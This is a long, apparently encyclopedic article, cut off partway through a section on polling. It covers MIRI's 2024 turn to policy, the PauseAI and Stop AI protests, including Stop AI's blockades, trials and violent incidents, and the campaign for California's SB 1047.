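# AI safety advocacy in 2024: MIRI's policy pivot, PauseAI, Stop AI and the SB 1047 campaign

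## Why MIRI turned from research to campaigning for a halt

AI safety advocates try to persuade governments, companies and voters to restrict the development of artificial intelligence because of the harm it might do. Most of their work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. The companies that make these models are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any mental work a person can do, and then superintelligence, which would be much better than humans at nearly all of it. Alignment is the problem of making such a system pursue what its makers or users intend. Nobody knows how to solve it for systems smarter than people, and many campaigners believe a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone.

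Two overlapping communities, rationalists and effective altruists, took up this worry early. Rationalists gather around LessWrong, a forum founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Effective altruists try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and have supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. For years both groups mostly backed research and gave quiet advice.

Slowing AI down became a subject of public debate in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* Yudkowsky replied in TIME that a pause was not enough, and that governments should impose an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large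 new training runs. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field according to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025).

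### Twenty years of changing plans

According to its own history, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based in Berkeley, California, began in 2000, when Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. He assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. After looking into the matter, he decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

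From 2006 to 2012 MIRI mostly built a community, and LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's essays of those years. From 2013 its researchers worked on the mathematical foundations of alignment, and in 2017 they started a programme closer to engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. They found no better approach, and in late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim". On 1 April 2022 he announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", as Kraus recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). The announcement was ostensibly an April Fools' joke, but its opening line, that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard, was close to what Yudkowsky had been writing in earnest.

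### The argument of January 2024

Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive the previous autumn, wrote in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the organization would put policy and communications ahead of research. Its communications work would serve the policy goal.

His argument starts with timing. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one answer of 52. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, which made it more plausible to them that AGI would need few or no new ideas.

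Alignment research was nowhere near ready for such a date. Bourgon wrote that technical understanding fell vastly short of what alignment required, and that most of the field was working on side questions or on versions of the problem that assumed the hard part away. MIRI expected human extinction if smarter-than-human AI arrived before the problem was solved. Its research leaders have since put the chance above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

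MIRI had believed most of this for years, but it had become more hopeful about an international agreement to stop AI. It had thought such an agreement so hard to reach and enforce that it put more hope in a technical solution, even though the technical work was making little progress. Then 2023 went better than its staff expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and, as Stewart wrote in MIRI's newsletter, it prompted some concerned questions at a White House press briefing. Hinton and Bengio spoke out. In December Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI risk by asking the sixteen guests, including Bourgon, for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI causing doomsday.

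Bourgon said that policy efforts of this kind seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. He also argued that even if officials refused to stop large training runs, the groundwork might be useful later, for instance after a serious AI disaster that did not kill everyone.

There is little evidence that campaigning could bring about a halt. Page views and a senator's opening question show that people would listen, but not that a government would accept what it would lose by stopping. Bourgon's argument did not need stronger evidence, though. If technical work had almost no chance of finishing in time, a small rise in the odds of a treaty was enough to make campaigning the better choice. The argument therefore depends on MIRI's pessimism about alignment, which drew most of the criticism.

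MIRI's main demand is that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until human understanding has "drastically changed" and nobody careless or malicious can get hold of such systems. The halt would have no end date, but it is not meant to be permanent. Bourgon wrote that never building superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy, though he doubted that regulators could tell when it had become safe to go on. Soares had suggested that researchers avoid this problem by leaving AGI alone and working on making humans smarter or emulating human brains in computers, because the risks would be lower and success easier to recognise. He and Yudkowsky think that people at their present level of ability should not attempt alignment at all.

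If governments lack the political will for a halt, MIRI asks for an off switch, the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decide to. This requires international controls on computing power, which every large training run needs in quantity, and procedures fast enough to use in an emergency.

### Dissent from staff and readers

A footnote to the strategy records an objection from a colleague named only as "Lisa". This is almost certainly Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme and is the only Lisa among the people Bourgon thanks for comments. Thiergart accepted a short push on policy, but thought research was MIRI's greater strength over the medium and long term, and wanted more staff for it. She wanted that research to support regulation, for example by working out how to base safety standards on sound measurements. She thought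 government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in the AI companies still needed technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments. She expected more from persuading them than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

MIRI moved partway toward her position. By April 2024 it had launched a technical governance team, initially Thiergart and Peter Barnett, to study the technical side of AI regulation. Her caution on the larger point looks sound so far, because nearly three years later no government has agreed to a halt.

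One LessWrong reader had a different worry, that MIRI had done harm by "giving up" because this had demoralised young people who might have solved the problem. Another had also found it demoralising, but replied that an organisation should do what it thinks works, not keep up a hopeless plan to trick others into trying. That seems right to me as a defence of MIRI's honesty, to the extent that MIRI's judgment was right. A longer comment challenged that judgment.

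The commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The failure of such a small and similar group is weak evidence that a problem is hopeless. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades searching for the ether because they assumed absolute rest existed, and Einstein made progress by dropping that assumption. The commenter wanted more people to develop their own approaches to alignment, and feared that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would discourage them. The history is a fair warning against despair, but it is less helpful against MIRI's claim that a breakthrough would probably not come in time, because nobody could have scheduled the discovery of special relativity.

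Wei Dai, who had been arguing with MIRI since at least 2011, criticised its choice of message. Yudkowsky had written that he no longer believed this civilisation would achieve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, partly because its institutions could not tell real alignment work from bogus work. Wei Dai asked how policymakers could then tell that Yudkowsky was right, and why the whole case for slowing down should rest on the difficulty of alignment. He warned that after a few years of apparent progress, real or fake, MIRI could lose its credibility and discredit everyone else who had called for a pause. He still thought a pause was more than justified, because he put the chance of losing most of the future's value through failed alignment at about one half, and the chance of losing it even if alignment succeeded at about the same.

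MIRI's side replied that the difficulty of alignment should be central because MIRI believes in it and the decision depends on it. Officials need not judge the strong version of the claim, since they can see for themselves that the problem is unsolved, that experts disagree on how to solve it, and that leading figures in the field think there is a serious chance of failure. Going by Wei Dai's own numbers, a campaign may need only that weaker claim.

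### Speaking bluntly

In May 2024 Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, published MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy*. Her stated objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. She argued that the usual compromises between legislators would make a law too weak to keep humanity alive. She thought they would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they themselves came to believe that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children". Other groups hoped to shift the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without seeming extreme, but she wanted to shatter it.

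MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Some of them lack the background to check the arguments, so MIRI also wanted to reach the advisers they trust, especially people with national security experience. It did not expect to win over a supermajority of recognised AI experts and did not think it needed to. It wanted to reach the general public because elected officials want to please voters. It also planned to keep talking to deeply technical people, who were its strongest supporters and the only audience able to test its claims.

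Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and save up credibility. She gave three reasons for refusing. First, plenty of organisations were already taking a pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public, which left room for a group that stated this view openly. Second, audiences were tired of political manoeuvring and noticed when someone was trying to manage them. Third, the measures MIRI wanted were so drastic that only the full message could motivate them.

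The last of these is the most important, and it follows from the size of the demand. Unlike a group that wants disclosure rules, a group that wants the whole industry to stop probably has to convince people that the world is ending. Duleba offered no evidence for the claim about tired audiences, although the response to the TIME article, which was as blunt as anything MIRI had published, counts in its favour. She conceded that MIRI might lose invitations in the short term. Effective altruists and rationalists still disagree about whether blunt speech works better than compromise.

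She also said the team would not organise protests or other grassroots campaigns, which did not suit its strengths, though some staff went to protests as individuals. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst ones it would be too late. It would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time and energy were already a bottleneck and MIRI hoped to find another spokesperson.

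### A slow start, then a bestseller

At the start of 2024 the communications team consisted of Duleba and Rob Bensinger, who had largely done the work himself since 2014. They hired three more people by the end of April, as Howe recounts in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, and toward the end of the year Duleba stepped back from managing the team. A new website missed its launch dates, partly because of the web developers but more because of the text. Senior staff knew the many ways clever readers misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had experience explaining difficult ideas to ordinary audiences, and each group doubted the other's approach. By spring Duleba had concluded that this disagreement was a major obstacle to finishing anything. MIRI had already decided how bluntly to speak, but only then did the team begin to find out what its listeners could follow, by testing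 messages and holding long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about the AI problem.

MIRI published little in 2024. When it posted a status update in December, a reader complained that the post contained barely any details of the year's work and asked why donors should choose MIRI over other groups. A staff member replied that the energy had gone into "revving up" and that donors might reasonably wait. In a similar exchange on LessWrong, MIRI's staff called the year's public output "quite small". MIRI expected to have spent $5.6 million in 2024, less than planned. With that saving and stock market gains, it expected to end December with $16 million, enough for two years, and it cancelled a planned fundraiser.

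In May 2025 the governance team published its main statement, a research agenda called *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which compares four ways to handle advanced AI. Governments could regulate lightly, much as they do now. One country could try to build advanced AI first and take unilateral control of its development worldwide. Rival countries could hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Or governments could build an off switch and then use it to halt development. The team judged that every option except the last carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The agenda treats the off switch as the first stage of a halt, whereas in 2024 MIRI had presented it as a fallback for governments unwilling to stop.

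*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, appeared on 16 September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list and won praise from Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and a retired three-star general. Some reviewers called it a must-read and others dismissed it; Kraus thought the argument depended on three unsettled questions. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) reported that members of Congress had told its staff the book influenced their thinking, and that conversations with policymakers were going better than a year earlier. MIRI added that it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress, according to *If Anyone Builds It,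 Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026).

MIRI published an annotated draft treaty alongside the book. Its governance team then developed the draft into a fuller text, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues present in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would stop dangerous advances in AI capabilities but let people keep using current, safe applications. Much of the practical detail is still open. For 2026, MIRI planned to research how inspectors could use tamper-resistant technology to verify what AI chips are doing, and what legislation would make such checks compulsory.

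### Money, and MIRI's position in late 2026

In its December 2024 update, MIRI said it did not know whether the people who had once funded alignment research would fund campaigning. A year later it held its first fundraiser since 2019, asking for $6 million. By then it had about seven communications staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and was spending about $7.1 million a year. When some readers pressed for concrete results, MIRI's staff replied that donors were paying for experiments, many of which would fail, with "the occasional home run". They said that anyone who wanted to buy a specific product should give MIRI less.

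About 350 donors gave $1.8 million to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, matched $1.6 million of it, bringing the total to $3.4 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that 195 of the donors were new, but the 155 returning ones gave 62% of the money. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. So old supporters had largely stayed with MIRI, but Moskovitz alone provided about three-fifths of what it raised in those months.

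MIRI has not changed its demand for a halt. In the spring of 2026 it published an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, urging the US government to lead the way to a global halt. It also started AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs, privacy and other subjects as well, hoping to attract readers who do not yet worry about extinction. In June Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier AI development. This is close to the off switch MIRI proposes but well short of a halt. MIRI nevertheless saw the statement as an opportunity and asked its supporters to press their representatives for a halt.

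A bigger opportunity came in September. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on September 9 that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Within days, it reports, the heads of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown. MIRI wrote that autumn that "the global conversation on AI has begun," but its leaders are no more hopeful about what will happen if AI development stays on its current course. Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026).

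MIRI has loosened its methods a little since Duleba's 2024 list. Its newsletter *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), which introduced the news service, also gave the time, address and registration link for a Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco on 11 July.

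## PauseAI's protests and Stop AI's blockades

MIRI decided not to organise protests. PauseAI was the largest group that did organise them. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023 after putting his job on hold because he feared AI. It began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us* page. That November it demonstrated at Bletchley Park in England during the first global summit on AI safety, which was held there by governments. It now has chapters in about a dozen countries. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist and used to work on wild animal welfare. PauseAI took its name from the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, and the institute is now its largest single funder, as Goldman reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

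### What PauseAI asked for

In 2024 PauseAI demanded that nobody train an AI system more powerful than GPT-4 until its developers could show that it was safe. It wanted governments to sign a treaty creating an international agency, and developers would need the agency's approval before a large training run and again before deploying the finished model. GPT-4 was then among the strongest models in public use, so the rule would have kept AI capabilities roughly where they were.

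PauseAI's pause would be worldwide and have no fixed end, so in practice it would look much like MIRI's halt. But PauseAI would let a project go ahead once it had passed a thorough safety evaluation, whereas MIRI doubted that regulators could tell when superintelligence had become safe. That doubt is a problem for PauseAI's proposal, because nobody has a test that the agency could rely on. The agency would have to refuse every application for the most capable models, at least for now, or it might give in to pressure and approve a dangerous model based on a weak test.

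Meindertsma pointed to two precedents for such a treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In 1995 they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before armies had put them into regular use. So countries can give up a technology together, sometimes before a disaster. But PauseAI is asking them to give up more. Manufacturers found substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and blinding lasers had little commercial value. Companies and governments expect enormous wealth and military power from advanced AI, and PauseAI has no substitute to offer them.

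### The protests of February and May 2024

On 12 February 2024, dozens of people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco as employees left for the evening. The month before, OpenAI had deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy, and within days it emerged that the Pentagon was a client. According to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*, the protesters wanted OpenAI to drop the Pentagon as a client and its engineers to quit their work on advanced AI. Elmore saw the policy change as proof that companies could not govern themselves, since OpenAI could rewrite its rules whenever they became inconvenient.

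PauseAI US did most of the organising, but it shared the event with No AGI, a group run by Sam Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician from Seattle. Kirchner opposed even safe AGI because he thought it would take away the work that gives people's lives meaning. He preferred research on emulating human brains, which Soares had also suggested as an alternative.

PauseAI's biggest effort of the year came on 13 May, when it held protests in thirteen countries, including Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway, a week before governments were due to meet in Seoul for their second AI summit. The crowds were small. In London about 20 people stood outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and chanted "stop the race, it's not safe", as Gordon reported in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024). Their complaints went beyond extinction.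 Tara Steele, a freelance writer, had seen demand for freelance writing fall sharply since ChatGPT appeared, though she came mainly because she feared what later models might do. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student, gave a speech accusing the companies of stealing other people's work to train their models.

PauseAI got very little of what it wanted from the Seoul summit, which produced no pause, no treaty and no agency with the power to refuse a training run. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised to publish safety frameworks saying which risks they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. These promises were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on AI safety and to link the public institutes that were starting to test models.

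In June 2025 PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking its public safety commitments. PauseAI describes the protest as its biggest up to then.

### The break over lawbreaking

PauseAI deliberately keeps its protests mild. Volunteers at PauseAI US sign an agreement to obey the law and remain nonviolent, and PauseAI counts property damage as violence. Organisers consult the authorities beforehand, reject signs that show blood or anything else a passer-by might see as a threat, and assign one volunteer to keep the pavement clear. Maxime Fournes, who now runs the global organisation, says its protesters stand in one place and perhaps deliver a message, without preventing anyone from going to work.

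Kirchner did want to prevent people from going to work. Through PauseAI he had met Guido Reichstadter, who climbed a bridge in Washington in 2022 to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), the two bonded over civil disobedience. PauseAI's leaders would not let them chain themselves to OpenAI's doors. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 the pair founded Stop AI in the San Francisco Bay Area, which wanted the government to shut down OpenAI and permanently ban AGI.

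### The plan to blockade OpenAI

Stop AI blocked a road and a gate at OpenAI's offices in September 2024, then announced a sit-in at the same gate for noon on 21 October. It claimed in a press release that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading the entrances of AI offices and data centres. The protesters planned to sit at the gate until police arrested them, return after their release, and carry on until a judge kept them in jail to await trial. In court they would plead necessity, a defence for people who break the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. If the defence succeeded, they thought they might be free to keep blocking entrances indefinitely.

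An organiser who posted the release on a forum for effective altruists was less confident, writing that a few people could be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw attention to it, but that stopping AI would take many communities acting together to restrict its data, labour, uses and hardware. This view is much more plausible, because a company can call the police or let its staff work from home, and the computers that train its models are usually somewhere else. A small group also cannot block many entrances while some of its members are in jail.

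The legal plan also had a weakness. The necessity defence depends on an emergency, and climate activists had tried it with mixed results. The press release cited experts who thought AGI could arrive that year. The organiser thought this made no sense, and wanted to rest the defence partly on harm OpenAI was already doing, for instance through deepfakes and disinformation.

### The claim of more than 99%

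The press release put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%, on the grounds that nobody can prove, by experiment or mathematics, that such a system will never want something that kills us. The lack of a safety proof may be a good reason not to build a system, but it does not establish how likely a disaster is. The organiser conceded that the reasoning had a gap and tried to fill it.

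The longer argument treats AGI as a population of hardware and software parts, which factories and programs copy with small variations. Parts with variations that help them survive and multiply become more common, as in natural selection. Machines can benefit from conditions that are deadly to people, such as extreme temperatures and harsh chemicals. Over time, the population would therefore reshape the world to suit itself, whatever goals its designers had given it. Only a control system that caught every harmful drift could prevent this, and the organiser thought such control was impossible in principle.

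Much of this depends on the word "eventually". If AGI brought a constant 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the chance of surviving *n* years would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls below 1% after about 4,600 years. Any constant annual risk above zero adds up to more than 99% over a long enough period. A 99% figure with no date is therefore little help in deciding whether to blockade an office next month. The annual risk might also fall if people or other machines got better at correcting the drift.

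The sharpest criticism on the forum was about publicity. One commenter thought the release would hurt Stop AI's cause because the figure was in bold red type and readers would notice nothing else. The commenter argued that anyone who checked would find that only a fringe believed the figure, even among people worried about AI, whereas climate protesters could at least point to a body of science. Another commenter replied that science gives little support to the idea that climate change will wipe out humanity either, and that this had not stopped groups like Extinction Rebellion. The two then argued over whether Extinction Rebellion makes that claim.

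The organiser broadly accepted the criticism. Extinction Rebellion's example suggests at most that a movement can survive an exaggerated claim. In the same press release, Stop AI cited a more defensible figure from polls in which AI experts gave a 14% to 30% chance of extinction. Even the low end would alarm most people, although the organiser warned that the range mixed two surveys of unequal quality.

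### Chains on a closed office

The sit-in went ahead, and Kirchner and Reichstadter soon faced trial over it and the two September blockades. On an events page, Stop AI invited supporters to court on 6 January 2025 but expected a delay. While the charges were pending, the group went to OpenAI's headquarters in the Mission Bay district on 22 February 2025. Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the front door handles, and he and others sat down in front of the doors. Police offered to let them continue a few feet away on the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026). The protesters refused, and officers cut the chain. Stop AI had said that at least six people would risk arrest, but KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported three arrests.

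The blockade took place on a Saturday, and the public broadcaster KQED pointed out that the offices were closed, so it is unlikely to have delayed AGI. Reichstadter defended the actions by saying they had "gotten attention around the world", which is closer to the organiser's modest theory than to the one in the press release. He also credited them with a stunt in November 2025, when a member of the defence team served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre.

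Stop AI was hostile to much of the AI safety movement. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes a protester who jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker a murderer. The speaker chaired a trust with a say in Anthropic's governance. Another protester started shouting during an event with Yoshua Bengio. The group also criticised Yudkowsky on social media, although he had been calling for a worldwide moratorium since before Stop AI existed.

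### Kirchner's disappearance

Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes. In September he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, demanding that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, meet him and call for an end to AI development. He ended the strike after 30 days without a reply. In October Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did.

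On 16 November Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting after an argument about the wording for a demonstration. Hall says Kirchner came to him that evening demanding the group's money, and punched him several times in the head when Hall refused. By Hall's account, Kirchner was apologetic the next morning but said the "nonviolence ship" had sailed for him. Stop AI kept Kirchner away from its funds, expelled him and told the police it was worried about what he might do.

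Early on Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Members found his West Oakland home unlocked and empty, so they warned the AI companies and again warned the police. Just before 11 that morning, police received a call about a man threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside and to remove their badges when they left, according to WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. An officer or dispatcher alleged over police radio that the suspect might have bought weapons, but no attack occurred. The same day, a judge issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest because he had missed a hearing in the blockade case. He was still missing in April 2026, when Goldman wrote about the group.

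Stop AI publicly disavowed Kirchner's actions and appealed to him to say he was safe. Its statement closed with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win," which one forum reader thought badly out of place on a day when hundreds of OpenAI employees had reason to be frightened. PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group's founding, but acknowledged taking part in the February 2024 protest alongside Kirchner.

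### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's house in San Francisco. About an hour later police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to smash his way in with a chair. He had a manifesto warning of human extinction from AI, according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026). Two days after the attack police arrested two more people over a gunshot near the house, though it was unclear whether the gunshot was related to Altman.

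Moreno-Gama had used both groups' online forums. PauseAI said he had joined its public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". On Stop AI's forum he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after hearing that it would.

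Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Elmore, who was travelling to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress, had to answer questions about a man she had "no reason to think" had much to do with PauseAI. Some critics blamed the movement's talk of extinction. Valerie Sizemore, by then one of Stop AI's five leaders, thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because such organising gives people something other than violence to do.

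### The trial

Stop AI had hoped for a trial at which a jury would consider the threat of extinction, and it got one in 2026. The defendant, Wynd Kaufmyn, had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years and had sat in front of the chained doors in February 2025. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity. A judge had quashed the subpoena for Altman in December, but the defence hoped to issue another. About 20 supporters, including Reichstadter, held a press conference before her first court appearance. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that no other news outlet attended.

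Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has long warned about uncontrolled AI, testified as an expert witness. In June the jury found Kaufmyn guilty on four misdemeanour counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The judge then dismissed the first count because of free speech concerns, according to her lawyer. The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could work off her fines with 128 hours of community service, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She entered jail on 14 August, and International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) described her as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest.

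The verdict ended the hope that a court would approve further blockades, at least in this case. The plan worked better as publicity, since Kaufmyn's jail term drew coverage as far away as Britain. By then Stop AI had begun moving its demonstrations to City Hall, because Kaufmyn thought legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies". PauseAI had addressed governments from the start. Other activists still used occupation. Four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours, and the protest ended in arrests, as Wilkins reported in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (2026).

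### Turnout

Crowds have grown since May 2024, when about 20 people protested in London. About 35 came to a Stop AI protest at OpenAI in early 2025, according to Golden Gate Xpress' *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji*. Some of them may have come mainly to demand an investigation into the death of Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. By early 2026, hundreds were marching outside the offices of DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. A protest in November 2026 reportedly drew about 1,000 people, but the evidence for that figure is weak.

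These numbers come from different cities and organisers, so they give only a rough idea of the trend. They also include people with different complaints. A week after the march of early 2026, demonstrators protested OpenAI's work for the Pentagon, which had also drawn dozens to the company's offices two years earlier. Much of the growth probably reflects wider anger about AI, and little of it reached Stop AI. About 20 people were present when Kaufmyn announced her sentence outside City Hall.

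## The campaign for California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* recounts that he became interested in AI at salons in the city where young researchers and activists discussed the technology's future. In September, the month Stop AI first blocked a gate at OpenAI's offices, Governor Gavin Newsom was considering the bill, which would have regulated the company.

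### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered versions of these models fine-tuned (trained further on new data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Before training, a developer had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut down training and every copy it controlled. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure or from an AI doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The bill required yearly outside audits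 of compliance from 2026. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or put the public in imminent danger, the state attorney general could sue for damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

The *Letter to CA state leadership* (2024), by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and stressed that companies would not need a licence. PauseAI wanted companies to need such permission before large training runs. The bill's shutdown rule resembled MIRI's off switch on a small scale, except that each developer would decide in advance when to use it, and its competitors would not have to stop.

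Neither PauseAI nor MIRI sponsored SB 1047, and neither appears among the supporters its sponsors listed after the campaign. MIRI expected legislative compromise to produce laws too weak to prevent extinction, and the bill was not meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### Who campaigned for it

In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and organise support. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, helped write the bill. Encode Justice, which teenagers had founded about four years earlier, claimed a thousand young members around the world and brought in youth activists and actors. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, wanted more people to share in the benefits of AI.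 According to Astral Codex Ten, it contributed CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for academics and startups that the legislature would still have had to fund.

The scientists' letter went out on 7 August. On 9 September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill, including Hinton and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence. They wrote that companies could feasibly test whether their strongest models might cause severe harm, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The Markup that employees were in the best position to guard against extinction (*Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill*, 2024). The bill would have protected employees who reported such concerns to the state.

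The actors had more varied reasons for supporting the bill. A letter from their union, SAG-AFTRA, focused on AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs, though a later open letter from people in show business focused more on existential risk. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill, complained that some of the actors dismissed catastrophic risk altogether and would support anything that hurt AI. He warned the safety movement against becoming a general anti-technology cause. The sponsors had less reason to mind the actors' motives, since a governor considering a veto would take a Hollywood union's support into account regardless.

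The campaign's website took the opposite approach to MIRI. Its volunteer guide, *How to help pass crucial AI safety legislation*, recommended letters of half a page to two pages and advised against "complex, philosophical, or highly technical points". The guide especially welcomed parents and people who rarely dealt with technology issues. An appeal on a forum for effective altruists, *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*, gave the phone numbers of the two leaders of the Assembly Appropriations Committee and the best days to call them.

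In their joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors counted more than 180 artists, 70 academic researchers and several large unions among the bill's supporters. Over 4,000 people phoned the governor's office in September and over 7,000 signed a petition. That was far more people than PauseAI drew to its protests that year but few for a state of nearly 40 million, so the coalition's main strength was its endorsers.

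### The polls

Both sides also claimed to have voters' support, and their polls produced opposite results. In May 2024 the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), in which 77% of 800 likely voters supported the proposal. The pollsters told respondents that companies would have to test for catastrophic risks, such as an AI shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, and add "reasonable safeguards", but the question didn't mention any costs or objections.

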